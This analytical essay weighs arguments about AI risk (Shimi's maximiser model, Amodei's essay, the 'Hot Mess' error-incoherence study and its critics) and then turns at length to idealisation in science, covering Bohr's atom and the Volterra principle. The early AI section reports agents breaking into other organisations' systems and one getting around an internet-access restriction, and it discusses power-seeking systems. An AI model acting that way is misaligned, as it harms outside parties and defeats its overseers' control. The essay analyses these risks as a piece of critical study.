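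Shimi agreed that trial and error is powerful. During the Apollo programme, engines shook or blew up and metal sheets warped, and engineers tested and repaired everything until it stopped breaking. But they could recover from a failed test. AI developers can't know how bad the next system's first failure could be if they don't know how powerful the system will be. Experience with weaker systems may also be a poor guide, because strong optimisation can bring about situations that were previously too unlikely to matter. And a repair may not have the expected effect. When a drug blocks one signalling pathway, some cancers survive by relying on another, and Shimi expects an AI system under strong optimisation to find other routes to the same result in a similar way.

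This reply shifts the burden of proof to people who expect gradual progress, but anyone who assumes that nobody will be able to interrupt a dangerous system also needs evidence. Shimi's remarks about speed, competition and coordination make that assumption plausible but don't establish it. Interruption is also a matter of degree. The harm a system does depends on how fast it acts, how long people take to notice and how long they take to stop it. Developers can work on all three, which would be a way of enforcing a limit in Shimi's sense.

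Events in 2026 provided some evidence about whether people can interrupt AI systems. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that AI agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' computer systems. OpenAI traced one attack to its own agents about a week after the attack ended, and Anthropic disclosed break-ins that had happened up to three months earlier. Both companies paused some training that summer, and in September OpenAI halted a training run after an agent got around a restriction on its internet access. People could therefore stop these systems, and companies were willing to delay their work to make them safer. But in some cases the companies intervened only after the systems had acted, and a stronger system might have done far more damage in the same time. The pauses were also voluntary, so they do not show what a company would do if its rivals refused to slow down.

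### Maximisers and trained systems

Shimi's paperclip maker and his utility maximiser both keep pushing towards one outcome. The usual argument that training will produce such systems is that developers train them on many different tasks, and power and resources help with nearly all of these, so a system might learn to seek power in general. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, rejects this argument as a proof that catastrophe is inevitable. He objects that it relies on an unstated assumption that the system has a single narrow goal. According to him, language models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations and personalities from the text they learn from, and later training mostly selects among these. Later training can also teach a model how to do a task, so the model need not work out its methods from the goal alone.

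Amodei still thinks the danger is real. He argues that some of the strange behaviour that training produces will be persistent and focused, and some of it will be destructive. For example, a model might imitate the rebellious machines of science fiction, or conclude that it is playing a video game in which it has to defeat everyone else. Like Shimi, he says we don't need one specific story, but he infers only that the risk is plausible. Commenters on *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a response to his essay, disagreed about whether the single-minded maximiser was a straw man. Shimi's model suggests that it partly is, since in Critch's story an economy can optimise without anyone in it having a single overriding goal.

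Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how consistently AI systems fail. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always outputs 13 has a squared error of 9, all from bias. A model that outputs 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same average squared error, but all from variance, because its average answer is correct. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the error "error-incoherence". They expect it to be low in a system that consistently pursues a wrong goal and high in one that fails at random.

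Hägele and colleagues gave several models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and two from OpenAI, multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually repeating each one at least 30 times. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the less consistent their errors were. Since harder questions take longer, they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate but clearly less consistent. This does not prove that long reasoning causes inconsistency, because a model may reason longer on attempts that have already gone wrong. *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* argues more generally that the experiments do not establish the paper's conclusion.

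The effect of model size was less clear. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they were about as inconsistent as smaller models, or somewhat more so. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks to imitate an optimiser that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily. Hägele and colleagues concluded that advanced AI systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

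RobertM (2026) replied in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that this measure has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. By this measure, a broken program that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent, and an almost flawless system can be incoherent. Suppose that an older model has an average error of 0.40, half of it from variance, and a newer one has an error of 0.10, of which 0.08 is variance. The error-incoherence has risen from 50 to 80 per cent, though the newer model has both lower bias and lower variance. This may also be why Amodei can say that models become more coherent as they improve. He means that they can complete longer tasks, even though their remaining failures may be more random.

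Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, answered that a system with almost no bias would still be reassuring, because any goal it pursued without being trained to would vary between copies and over time. Another reply from the paper's side, under RobertM's essay, accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence.

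We also learn little from the experiments about Shimi's modest but loose goal. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers, and they believe the training objectives for these tasks roughly matched what the designers intended. They acknowledge that bias would come to dominate if the objective were wrong, because a more capable model would follow the wrong objective more accurately. A system that turned the Earth into paperclip factories would have made no error as measured by its proxy.

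The paper also argues on theoretical grounds that systems that optimise a fixed goal are a vanishingly small part of all possible systems that change over time, so developers should not expect to get one without considerable effort. RobertM quotes a reply by an AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, that systems that produce grammatical English are also vanishingly rare. Training is a directed search, so the rarity of a property among all possible systems is little evidence about whether training will produce it. AI companies are also making a considerable effort to build systems that can work on hard problems for a long time.

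A commenter on RobertM's essay thinks that both sides put too much weight on coherence. He suggests that Google is less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, in that its activities fit together less well, but it is far more capable. People also take up new projects without needing them all to serve a single purpose. He still considers advanced AI extremely dangerous. If people live next to an ant colony and have their own ideas about how things should be, the ants' wishes will soon stop mattering, even if the people have no single overriding goal. The evidence against maximisers does not undermine this argument, but the argument predicts less than Shimi's model. For example, it gives no reason to expect that a system asked for 20 billion paperclips would keep adding safeguards after making the paperclips.

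## Checking a model by relaxing its assumptions

Shimi suggested testing his model of AI risk by dropping one of its conditions and seeing whether the danger remains. Philosophers of science call this de-idealisation, which means replacing a false assumption with a more realistic one and seeing what changes. A standard example is the model of the atom that Niels Bohr published in 1913. Physicists improved it this way with great success until they reached a case where no such change worked.

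### Bohr's atom

Hydrogen in a discharge tube gives off light only at certain wavelengths, called spectral lines. Physicists already had a rule for these wavelengths:

1/λ = R(1/n₁² − 1/n₂²)

Here λ is the wavelength, n₁ and n₂ are whole numbers with n₂ larger than n₁, and R is the Rydberg constant. With n₁ = 2 and n₂ = 3, for example, the rule gives a red line at 656 nanometres. Physicists had measured R but could not explain its value.

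In Bohr's model, an electron circles the nucleus and gives off light when it jumps to a lower orbit. The model rests on several assumptions that were doubtful or plainly false:

- The nucleus stays still, as if it were infinitely heavy.
- The electron is a small particle that follows a definite orbit.
- Only certain orbits are possible, and an electron in one of them gives off no light. According to classical physics, a circling charge radiates all the time.
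- The electron obeys Newton's mechanics, although in the lowest orbit it moves at 1/137 of the speed of light.
- The orbit is a circle. (Bohr allowed for ellipses, but used circles for convenience.)

The third assumption conflicted most openly with the physics of the day, but quantum mechanics later kept a version of it. Physicists had to give up the definite orbits instead.

Vickers (2012), in *Historical Magic in Old Quantum Theory?*, sets out how Bohr derived R in a lecture at the end of 1913:

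1. The frequency of the light is the energy that the electron loses divided by Planck's constant h. To match the rule for the wavelengths, the orbits must have energies of −hcR/n², where c is the speed of light and n numbers the orbits.
2. When n is very large, neighbouring orbits are so close together that classical physics should apply. The light from a jump of one step, whose frequency is about 2cR/n³, must then have the same frequency as the electron's motion around the nucleus.
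3. In Newton's mechanics, an electron of mass m and charge e with this energy circles a nucleus of charge Ze at a frequency f, where

f² = 2(hcR/n²)³/(π²mZ²e⁴)

4. Setting f equal to 2cR/n³ makes n cancel out and leaves

R = 2π²mZ²e⁴/(h³c)

For hydrogen, Z is 1. The result agreed with the measured constant to within 1 per cent, although Bohr had used only quantities that physicists had measured in other ways.

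### Letting the nucleus move

Bohr also claimed some lines that astronomers had attributed to hydrogen. The astronomer Williamina Fleming had discovered them in the light of the star ζ Puppis, and in 1912 the British spectroscopist Alfred Fowler produced them in a tube containing hydrogen and helium. Bohr thought they came from ionised helium, a helium atom that has lost one of its two electrons. Its nucleus has twice the charge of hydrogen's, so Z² is 4, and the lines should obey

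1/λ = 4R(1/4² − 1/k²) = R(1/2² − 1/(k/2)²)

This explains the confusion, because the lines coincide with those of hydrogen when k is even and look like hydrogen lines with halves in place of whole numbers when k is odd.

Fowler objected that Bohr's formula did not quite fit the measurements. It predicts that the Rydberg constant for ionised helium is exactly 4 times that for hydrogen, but AIP's *The spectrum of He+ as a proving ground for Bohr’s model* gives the measured ratio as about 4.0016. Because of this difference, the helium line for k = 6 is about 0.27 nanometres from the red hydrogen line, a gap that spectroscopists could easily measure.

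Bohr answered in the journal Nature in October 1913 by giving up the fixed nucleus. If the nucleus has a finite mass M, it and the electron both circle their common centre of mass. Let r be the distance between them. The electron is then rM/(m + M) from the centre, and if it goes round at angular speed ω, the force on it must be

Ze²/r² = m × rM/(m + M) × ω² = μrω², where μ = mM/(m + M)

This is the equation for a fixed nucleus with μ, called the reduced mass, in place of m. The same substitution in the formula for R gives

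R = R∞/(1 + m/M)

where R∞ is the value for an infinitely heavy nucleus with the same charge. A hydrogen nucleus is about 1,836 times as heavy as an electron, and a helium nucleus about 7,294 times. The ratio is therefore

R(He)/R(H) = 4 × (1 + 1/1,836)/(1 + 1/7,294) = 4.00163

Fowler accepted that this agreed with the measurements. When Albert Einstein heard of the result, he said that Bohr's theory "must then be right".

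The correction was convincing partly because Bohr had nothing to adjust. The masses of the electron and the nuclei were already known, whereas van der Waals had to fit his two constants to each gas. The correction also applied to cases nobody had in mind in 1913. Hydrogen with a nucleus twice as heavy should have a red line 0.18 nanometres from the ordinary one, and in 1932 Harold Urey and his colleagues reported finding this heavy hydrogen, or deuterium, from lines shifted in this way.

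But the test also needed good measurements. AIP calculated that the two sets of wavelengths Edward Pickering published for ζ Puppis in 1897 would have given ratios of 4.0010 and 4.0001. With the second set, letting the nucleus move would have seemed to make the model worse.

### Sommerfeld's ellipses

A good spectroscope shows that some hydrogen lines are really several lines very close together, which physicists call fine structure. In 1916 the German physicist Arnold Sommerfeld explained this by relaxing two more of Bohr's assumptions. One was that orbits are circular. Sommerfeld also allowed ellipses, but only of certain shapes. An electron at the lowest energy level has one possible orbit, a circle. At the next level it has a circle and one ellipse, at the level after that a circle and two ellipses, and so on. A second whole number, k, specifies the shape, and the orbit is a circle when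 k = n.

In Newton's mechanics, all orbits at one level have the same energy. But an electron in an ellipse speeds up as it nears the nucleus, and by Einstein's theory of relativity this changes its energy slightly. Sommerfeld found

E(n, k) = −(hcRZ²/n²)[1 + (α²Z²/n²)(n/k − 3/4) + …]

where α is about 1/137. For hydrogen at n = 2, the circle and the ellipse differ in energy by α²/4, or about 13 parts in a million. In ionised helium the gap is 16 times as wide, because it grows with Z⁴, so helium was a better place to look for it. Friedrich Paschen measured the helium lines and wrote to Sommerfeld that they agreed "most beautifully" with his formula.

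Physicists still use the formula, but they now explain it differently. In quantum mechanics the electron has no orbit, and the splitting depends partly on its spin, a property that nobody had proposed in 1916. According to one textbook that Vickers quotes, Sommerfeld left out spin and averaged the effect of relativity in the classical way, and these two errors happen to cancel for hydrogen.

Vickers argues that the true parts of Sommerfeld's model could not have produced the formula on their own. Whatever Sommerfeld got right is also part of quantum mechanics. If those parts were enough to derive the formula, physicists could derive it in quantum mechanics without spin, and they cannot. Paul Dirac showed in 1928 that spin follows from combining quantum mechanics with relativity, so a defender might reply that spin is not an extra assumption. This hardly helps Sommerfeld, because he did not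 have Dirac's equation either.

### Two electrons

An ordinary helium atom has two electrons. Bohr's simplest picture put them on opposite sides of one circular orbit of radius r. The nucleus pulls each electron with a force of 2e²/r², and the other electron, at a distance of 2r, pushes it away with a force of e²/4r². Each therefore moves as if it were alone with a nucleus of charge 1.75. Removing the electron from hydrogen takes 13.6 electronvolts (a unit of energy), so removing both electrons from helium should take

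2 × 1.75² × 13.6 = 83.3 electronvolts

Removing the last electron from ionised helium takes 4 × 13.6 = 54.4 eV of this. That leaves 28.9 eV for the first electron, compared with a measured value of 24.6 eV.

The earlier remedies are far too small to correct an error of 17 per cent. Letting the nucleus move changes the energy by about one part in 7,000, and relativity changes it even less. Physicists tried other arrangements of the orbits. In 1923 Hendrik Kramers calculated the energy for two orbits tilted against each other and got about 20.7 electronvolts, which was too low by nearly as much as Bohr's figure was too high. The calculated helium lines were wrong too. After 1925 physicists replaced the orbits with quantum mechanics, and in 1929 Egil Hylleraas used it to calculate the energy to within about 0.1 per cent.

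The same model was correct to five significant figures for helium with one electron but wrong at the second for helium with two. *What Helium Teaches Us about the Success and Failure of Dynamical Theories* argues that philosophers cannot explain both results just by asking whether the things in the model exist. Helium does have energy levels, as Bohr supposed, but the failure came from the states that the theory assigned to the atom.

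### Why McMullin trusted improvable models

In 1985, Ernan McMullin used Bohr's model to argue that scientists should trust an idealised model if they can improve it by removing its idealisations one after another. The improvements should come from the model itself, rather than being invented to save it from a failed prediction. They did in Bohr's case, since anyone who pictures an electron circling a nucleus can see that the nucleus ought to move a little. McMullin argued that improving a model this way "will work only if the original model idealizes the real structure of the object".

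The philosopher Daniel Nolan has asked why a theory's repeated need for improvement should count in its favour. Schindler, in *Theoretical fertility McMullin-style*, thinks McMullin can reply that a theory deserves more credit for a result its supporters reached by removing a simplification they had always known about than for one they accommodated with a patch. Isaac Newton, for example, first treated the sun as fixed when he calculated the planets' orbits, and later made the reasonable and expected change of letting the sun and planets circle a common centre.

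Schindler nevertheless concludes that the history of the Bohr-Sommerfeld model does not support McMullin's larger claim that such improvements show a model to be roughly true. Of the two relaxations described above, only Bohr's seems to have worked for something like the reason McMullin gives. Quantum mechanics still uses the reduced mass, but it has no orbits and so nothing that corresponds to Sommerfeld's ellipses. In 1916, however, nobody could tell the two cases apart, because both changes removed a known simplification and led to excellent agreement with experiment.

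### Assumptions that nobody can simply reverse

McMullin's account seems to imply that scientists start with a full picture of the world, simplify it and can put the details back. Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, object that this is not how people build models. They usually start with something simple, and may never have had the details that they are supposed to restore. With examples mostly from economics, Knuuttila and Morgan describe four kinds of work that can be involved in making a model more realistic:

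- *Recomposing.* An economist who adds a missing cause may find that it changes the effects of those already in the model. Factors that are negligible one by one may also matter together.
- *Reformulating.* The mathematics may depend on the assumption. Many economists think that markets only tend towards equilibrium, as people react to one another over time. But economic data often come at such long intervals that a model fitted to them has to treat all the reactions as simultaneous, which amounts to assuming equilibrium.
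- *Concretising.* In 1921 Frank Knight imagined an economic agent with perfect knowledge of the present and future. It may seem easy to take some of this knowledge away. But Knight later remarked that such an agent was really a slot machine, with no need of intelligence. To make the agent realistic, an economist would have to supply a theory of how people reason.
- *Situating.* A model has to fit a particular place or subject. An experiment to reduce poverty may succeed in one region and fail in another. When economists applied supply and demand to labour, they had to describe unemployed people as choosing leisure, whether or not there were any jobs.

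As these examples show, de-idealisation can be hard and may need new ideas, but it is sometimes easy. Physicists already understood the mass of the nucleus, and changing it in Bohr's model left the rest of his derivation intact. Modigliani and Miller could add tax to their theorem almost as easily. Peruzzi and Cevolani (2021), in *Defending De-idealization in Economic Modeling*, use a case study of three models of how firms in an industry behave to answer the suggestion that economists do not de-idealise their models.

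The philosopher Angela Potochnik raised a different objection in a 2017 book. She called idealisations "rampant" and "unchecked", and argued that scientists make little effort to remove them or even control their influence. Biologists, for instance, often treat a population as infinite, which removes the effects of chance on inheritance. They may do so even when the population is small enough for chance to matter, because they want to study something else. Potochnik doesn't consider this a mistake, and thinks a more accurate model would only distract them.

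### Three kinds of check

Luo and Chua reply that the critics attack an idealised version of de-idealisation, in which scientists must compare a model with a complete description of the world. By that standard, scientists could never justify using a model. Justifying Bohr's model would have required a theory of what is inside a proton. But a scientist can instead compare a model with measurements, or with another false model that she has reason to think is more realistic in the respects that matter. How closely the model must match depends on what she wants to know.

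In intra-model de-idealisation, the strictest of their three checks, the scientist varies a quantity within one family of models and shows that the results approach those of the idealised model. Bohr atoms with nuclei of different masses form such a family, because R = R∞/(1 + m/M) approaches R∞ as the nuclear mass M increases. Assuming a fixed nucleus makes R about 0.05 per cent too large for hydrogen. A physicist can ignore this error when calculating R to within 1 per cent, but must account for it to tell helium lines from hydrogen lines.

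This check is not always possible. In some models of space, for example, the energy jumps instead of converging as physicists shrink the cosmological constant to zero. Other models have no single quantity to vary.

The earliest models of black holes, for example, described a perfectly spherical, unchanging object with infinite curvature of space and time at its centre. Many physicists suspected that this point, called a singularity, was a product of the perfect symmetry. They could not gradually reduce the symmetry, because Einstein's equations were too hard to solve without it. In 1965 Roger Penrose dropped the symmetry altogether and assumed only a few general conditions and a region where gravity is so strong that even light sent outwards is drawn together. He proved that some paths through space and time must then end abruptly. Demetrios Christodoulou later showed that such regions can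 form under quite general conditions.

Luo and Chua call this inter-model de-idealisation, because it involves looking for the same feature in a different family of models. It is less exact, partly because people have to judge whether the feature is the same. An abrupt end to a path does not always imply infinite curvature, or vice versa. Luo and Chua think the two ideas are close enough, because both mark a point beyond which Einstein's theory cannot describe what happens.

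The other family of models may even describe a different phenomenon. Physicists can define the energy of gravitational waves precisely only in models where space is perfectly flat at an infinite distance. Henrique Gomes and Carlo Rovelli defend these models by comparing them with models of radio waves. In both cases, the result at a large finite distance is almost the same as at infinity, and the wave can heat a detector. This supports the idea that gravitational waves carry energy, provided the two kinds of wave are physically alike and do not merely obey similar equations.

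Measurement de-idealisation compares a series of improved models with a growing body of measurements. The errors should shrink as the model improves, and their pattern should suggest what to change next. A single correct prediction is only weak evidence for a model. When Newton calculated how fast the moon's orbit itself turns, he got only about half the observed rate, which made some astronomers doubt his law of gravity. In the eighteenth century Alexis Clairaut carried the calculation one stage further, and most of the error disappeared.

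Luo and Chua's other examples are not all so clear. The Ising model represents a magnet as a grid of tiny arrows that can only point up or down, and physicists also use it to describe how a gas turns into a liquid. In the 1960s they compared predictions of δ, a number that describes how pressure varies with volume near the critical point, where the difference between liquid and gas disappears. Older theories gave 3, the Ising model gave 5.2, and experiments suggested about 4.2. The Ising model was only slightly closer, with an error of 1.0 against 1.2. The case for it rests much more on later calculations and experiments, which agreed with each other.

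McMullin thought that a correction without a theoretical justification made a model suspect, however good its predictions. Luo and Chua consider this too strict. In 1949 Freeman Dyson presented a method of calculation for quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and charged particles, although he could not prove that its series of corrections added up to a finite answer. He said that its success in applications would have to justify it. Physicists went on to predict new effects correctly with the method, but they found a theoretical explanation only in the 1970s. Its successful predictions seem to have given them good reason to use it before then.

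Sommerfeld's model shows how much these checks can establish. It passed two of them, because it contained Bohr's model as a limiting case and agreed with experiment. That justified using its formula for hydrogen, but not believing that electrons followed elliptical orbits. Luo and Chua can accept this, since they only claim that a check supports certain inferences within certain limits. But their account relies on scientists to judge which of two models is more realistic, and in 1916 almost everyone would have said that relativistic ellipses were more realistic than circles. Physicists learned that both models were wrong when the errors for other atoms did not shrink.

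This is a good answer to anyone who thinks idealisations cannot be checked at all. It is a weaker answer to Potochnik, who was describing what scientists usually do, because some successful checks in physics do not show that most idealisations are checked.

### Whether falsehood itself helps

Even when an idealisation has passed every reasonable check, philosophers disagree about whether people learn something from the false assumption or only from what is true in the model.

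Potochnik (2026) defends the first view in *Abandoning Veritism*, arguing that an explanation need not consist of truths. One of her examples is game theory, which biologists use to explain why bacteria cooperate and political scientists use to explain why governments do. The models assume that a strategy spreads in proportion to its success. This is not exactly true of bacteria, whose traits depend on genes, or of governments. But if a biologist replaced this assumption with the correct genetics, the explanation would no longer cover governments, which have no genes, and would lose the pattern common to both. Potochnik adds that the false assumption is informative because it shows that the details of inheritance do not prevent the pattern.

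She also thinks her view makes better sense of what scientists do. They keep using the ideal gas law when they could use van der Waals's equation. They keep several explanations of the same thing, such as game-theoretic and genetic explanations of cooperation, without trying to merge them. What they leave out depends on what they are curious about. After a wildfire in North America, for example, mountain bluebirds often settle first, and more aggressive western bluebirds later displace them. A biologist studying why some western bluebirds stay at home needs different simplifications from one studying what makes the species aggressive.

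Catherine Elgin had earlier called useful idealisations "felicitous falsehoods". A smooth curve drawn through scattered measurements is inaccurate for nearly all of them, but it may reveal a connection that the scatter obscures. Elgin thinks a claim only has to be true enough for its role in an argument or theory. Potochnik, in *The Diverse Aims of Science*, agrees but adds that what counts as true enough also depends on the purpose of the research. She also objects to Elgin's description of the ideal gas law as a rough scheme to correct later, because many scientists use it without ever correcting it.

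Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, take the opposite view. They grant that idealisations make calculations easier and draw attention to important features, but regard this as convenience and not as a contribution to knowledge. Their test is whether someone could learn the same thing without the false assumption, perhaps with more work. They apply it to the ideal gas law, using the virial equation:

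PV/nRT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + …

R is the gas constant, V in the correction terms is the volume per mole, and B, C and so on represent the effects of molecules on one another in pairs, threes and larger groups. For carbon dioxide at room temperature and normal pressure, B/V is about −0.005. A chemist can see from this that the forces between molecules hardly matter in a thin gas, without pretending that those forces do not exist. If the term had been large, setting it to zero would have misled her. Sullivan and Khalifa conclude that the idealisation is valuable only so far as it approximates the truth.

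One philosopher Sullivan and Khalifa criticise is Michael Strevens, who is otherwise strict about truth in explanation but thinks that setting the forces to exactly zero is a striking way to show that they make no difference. Sullivan and Khalifa answer that a striking statement can just as easily mislead. They imagine people who grasp that Einstein's intelligence has no effect on gases only by supposing that the gas molecules are a community that has banished him. The story leads them to a truth, but nobody would count it as a contribution to physics.

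Sullivan and Khalifa also discuss a modern successor to Bohr's orbits. In certain quantum systems, an electron's wave is concentrated along the paths that a classical particle would follow, and Alisa Bokulich argues that these imaginary paths explain the pattern better than quantum mechanics alone. They reply that physicists have derived the pattern from quantum mechanics without the paths, and that people who prefer the classical explanation may be confusing a model that is easy to read with one that helps them understand the world.

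This works well when a more accurate method exists, as it does for gases, but less well for their examples from economics. They say that economists can study the effect of debt on a company's value directly from statistics, "without appeal to idealization". But such studies usually rely on simplifying assumptions too, such as that each factor has a constant effect. Rice's doubts about separating a model's true parts from its false ones also apply here.

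Part of the disagreement is about what counts as knowledge or understanding. Sullivan and Khalifa allow that scientists may be able to understand something only through a model simple enough to read, but they deny that this makes simplicity valuable in the same way as truth. Potochnik holds that understanding is partly a state of mind, so anything indispensable for reaching it has the same kind of value as truth. Sullivan and Khalifa also say that they only want to shift the burden of proof, and Potochnik does the same in the other direction.

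The two views can still lead to different choices. Suppose a biologist has a simple model of cooperation and a program that simulates every gene and takes no effort to run. If the simple model's only advantage was saving effort, she should now prefer the simulation, at least if it also makes the important causes easy to see. On Potochnik's view, she may still have a reason to keep the simple model, because it shows what bacteria have in common with governments, which a perfect simulation of bacteria does not.

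A model's record of successful predictions does not by itself settle whether to use it. Sommerfeld's formula can safely be used to calculate the wavelengths of hydrogen's lines, but someone who wants to know why the lines split should use quantum mechanics, even though it gives the same numbers for most purposes.

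## Checking a conclusion by changing the assumptions behind it

Physicists could correct Bohr's model of the atom because they already knew how heavy the nucleus was and how it should move. Ecologists rarely have such a good background theory. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, estimated that a faithful model of interacting, evolving species might need a hundred simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, some of which would each take a lifetime. Nobody could solve these equations, and even if someone did, the solution would be incomprehensible.

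The biologist Richard Levins accepted that every usable model in his field would be false, and looked for a way to tell which conclusions came from the biology and which from the simplifications. He proposed studying the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify everything else differently. If they all lead to a similar conclusion, it probably doesn't depend on the details of any one model. "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies," he wrote. He called such a conclusion a robust theorem.

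### A robust theorem and a fragile one

Levins's example of a robust theorem is that species in an uncertain environment evolve to cope with a wide range of conditions. Suppose specialists leave 3 offspring each in wet conditions and 0.2 in dry ones, while generalists leave 1.2 in either. If every animal spends half its life in wet places and half in dry ones, specialists do better, averaging 1.6 offspring. If whole years are wet or dry, generalists do better, because a wet year and a dry year together multiply their numbers by 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 and the specialists' by 3 × 0.2 = 0.6.

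Levins reached this conclusion with three models. One had two distinct environments, and another had a continuous range of them. In both, he ignored genetics and worked out only which population would do best, so he added a third model, with one gene in two variants, to see whether inheritance would prevent that outcome. In all three models, uncertainty favoured breadth, while an environment that was varied but predictable favoured specialists.

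He contrasted this with the claim that species capable of growing fast have smaller populations on average. It follows from a standard equation for a population x with growth rate r and a limit K set by the environment:

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

When K fluctuates, a high r makes the population grow faster when it is below the limit, but also crash faster when it is above it. Nobody intended the second effect when they defined r. The claim reverses if predators from outside remove a constant fraction p of the population, which then settles at K(1 − p/r). With K = 100 and p = 0.2, that is 60 animals when r is 0.5 and 80 when r is 1, so the faster-growing species is more numerous. Levins concluded that the claim was interesting but too fragile to state as a biological fact.

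### The Volterra principle

The best-known robust theorem in ecology began with fish. During the First World War there was less fishing in the Adriatic, and the catches contained a larger proportion of predatory fish. When fishing recovered after the war, the proportion fell again. (The statistician Egon Pearson disputed these figures in 1927.) The mathematician Vito Volterra explained the change with a model of one predator and one prey species. He noted in *Variations and Fluctuations of the Number of Individuals in Animal Species* (1928) that Alfred Lotka had already studied the same case. If V is the number of prey and P the number of predators, then

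dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = baVP − mP

Here r is the growth rate of the prey, a the rate at which predators catch them, b the number of new predators per prey caught, and m the death rate of the predators. Neither population changes when

P = r/a and V = m/(ab)

The number of predators thus depends on how fast the *prey* grow, and the number of prey depends on how fast the *predators* die. With r = 1, a = 0.1, b = 0.5 and m = 0.5, there are 10 predators and 10 prey.

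Now suppose that a poison, or a fishing net, adds 0.2 to the death rate of both. The growth rate of the prey falls to 0.8 and the death rate of the predators rises to 0.7, so

P = 0.8/0.1 = 8 and V = 0.7/0.05 = 14

Something that kills both species therefore leaves more prey and fewer predators than before, a result called the Volterra principle. For example, a farmer who sprays both a pest and its natural enemies may end up with more of the pest.

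The model is too simple for anyone to trust this result straight away. Its populations never settle down but go round in cycles for ever, and the equilibrium only gives their averages. If nothing ate the prey, they would also multiply without limit. Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, asked which of its predictions would survive more realistic assumptions. He first gave the prey a carrying capacity K, a number above which the environment cannot support them, by replacing rV with rV(1 − V/K). The endless cycles disappear, and the populations settle at their equilibrium. He then also let the predators get full, so that each catches

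c(1 − e^(−aV/c))

prey in a unit of time, and never more than c. With the same numbers as before, K = 50 and c = 2, the equilibrium moves like this:

| Model | Before the poison | After the poison | Share of prey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 prey, 10 predators | 14 prey, 8 predators | 50% → 64% |
| With a carrying capacity | 10 prey, 8 predators | 14 prey, 5.2 predators | 56% → 73% |
| With a carrying capacity and predators that get full | 13.9 prey, 10 predators | 24.1 prey, 5.5 predators | 58% → 81% |

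The cycles were therefore a product of the original assumptions, but the principle was not. (Weisberg represents the poison as a lower r and not as a separate death rate. That would give 5.8 predators instead of 5.2 in the second row and the same conclusion.)

### A case where the principle fails

Three agreeing models are not many, and a fourth might disagree. The philosopher Tim Räz replaced the list with a single proof in *The Volterra Principle Generalized* (2017). Let g(V) be the growth rate of the prey per head, before any are eaten, and p(V) the number that each predator catches. At equilibrium, births replace the prey that predators catch, so g(V)V = p(V)P, and the number of predators per prey is

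P/V = g(V)/p(V)

A poison makes predators die faster, so each has to catch more prey to keep the predator population steady, which requires a larger prey population. That raises p. The poison also lowers g directly, and crowding among the more numerous prey may lower it further. Since g falls and p rises, there must be fewer predators per prey. All three models in the table are special cases.

The proof needs two assumptions. Predators have to catch more when prey are more common, and prey must not grow faster per head when there are more of them. Räz shows that the principle can fail without the second. This assumption is sometimes false, for example when animals in a small population have trouble finding mates. Suppose that near the equilibrium of the original model the growth rate is g = 0.2V − 1, which is still 1 when there are 10 prey but 1.8 when there are 14. The poison again moves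 the prey to 14, but now

P = (1.8 − 0.2)/0.1 = 16

and the share of prey *falls*, from 50 to 47 per cent.

Weisberg and Reisman overlooked this exception in *The Robust Volterra Principle* (2008). According to Räz, they claimed that the principle holds, other things being equal, whenever more predators mean fewer prey and more prey mean more predators. Both conditions hold in the example.

It is less clear that anyone would see the exception in nature, because the equilibrium of 14 prey and 16 predators is unstable. The slightest disturbance would send both populations into wider and wider swings, and an ecologist could infer little about their averages from the equilibrium. Räz recognises the difficulty but says that the principle fails at a stable equilibrium in other models. His own condition for stability makes this doubtful. An equilibrium is stable only if p rises proportionally faster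 than g as prey become more common, but a small dose of poison can break the principle only if g rises proportionally faster than p. A large dose might still break it by moving the populations past an unstable range to a different stable equilibrium.

Stability also matters for Weisberg's third model. Its equilibrium is stable with the numbers in the table, but the populations would cycle if the carrying capacity were 100. Räz points out that the average over such a cycle need not equal the equilibrium, so the principle needs a further argument even in this model.

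### Can false models support a conclusion?

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected to the whole method. Suppose that several models imply a result R. If we know that one of them is true, then R is true. If we know that they are all false, their agreement proves nothing, because false premises can imply false conclusions. If we don't know whether any of them is true, we don't know whether R is either. Levins had recommended the method for models known to be false, the case in which it seems useless. Orzack and Sober also suspected him of offering a way to confirm claims about nature without observing it.

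In *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (1993), Levins answered that a model is not simply true or false. It has a core C, which biologists believe or want to test, and a variable part that they add for convenience. If the variable parts are V₁, V₂ and so on, and

C and V₁ together imply R,

C and V₂ together imply R, …

then C implies R whenever *any* of the variable parts is true. If they cover every possibility, C implies R by itself. If they don't, a wider range of them still gives more reason to think that R comes from the core. Observation enters when biologists choose the core, and again when they test what follows from it.

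This reply is better than it may look, but it concedes something. If the core is true and the variable parts cover every possibility, one of the models must be true as a whole, and Orzack and Sober had already accepted the inference in that case. Levins adds a use for the method in the cases between that one and complete ignorance. He also concludes only "if C, then R", so a biologist who wants to assert R needs separate evidence for C.

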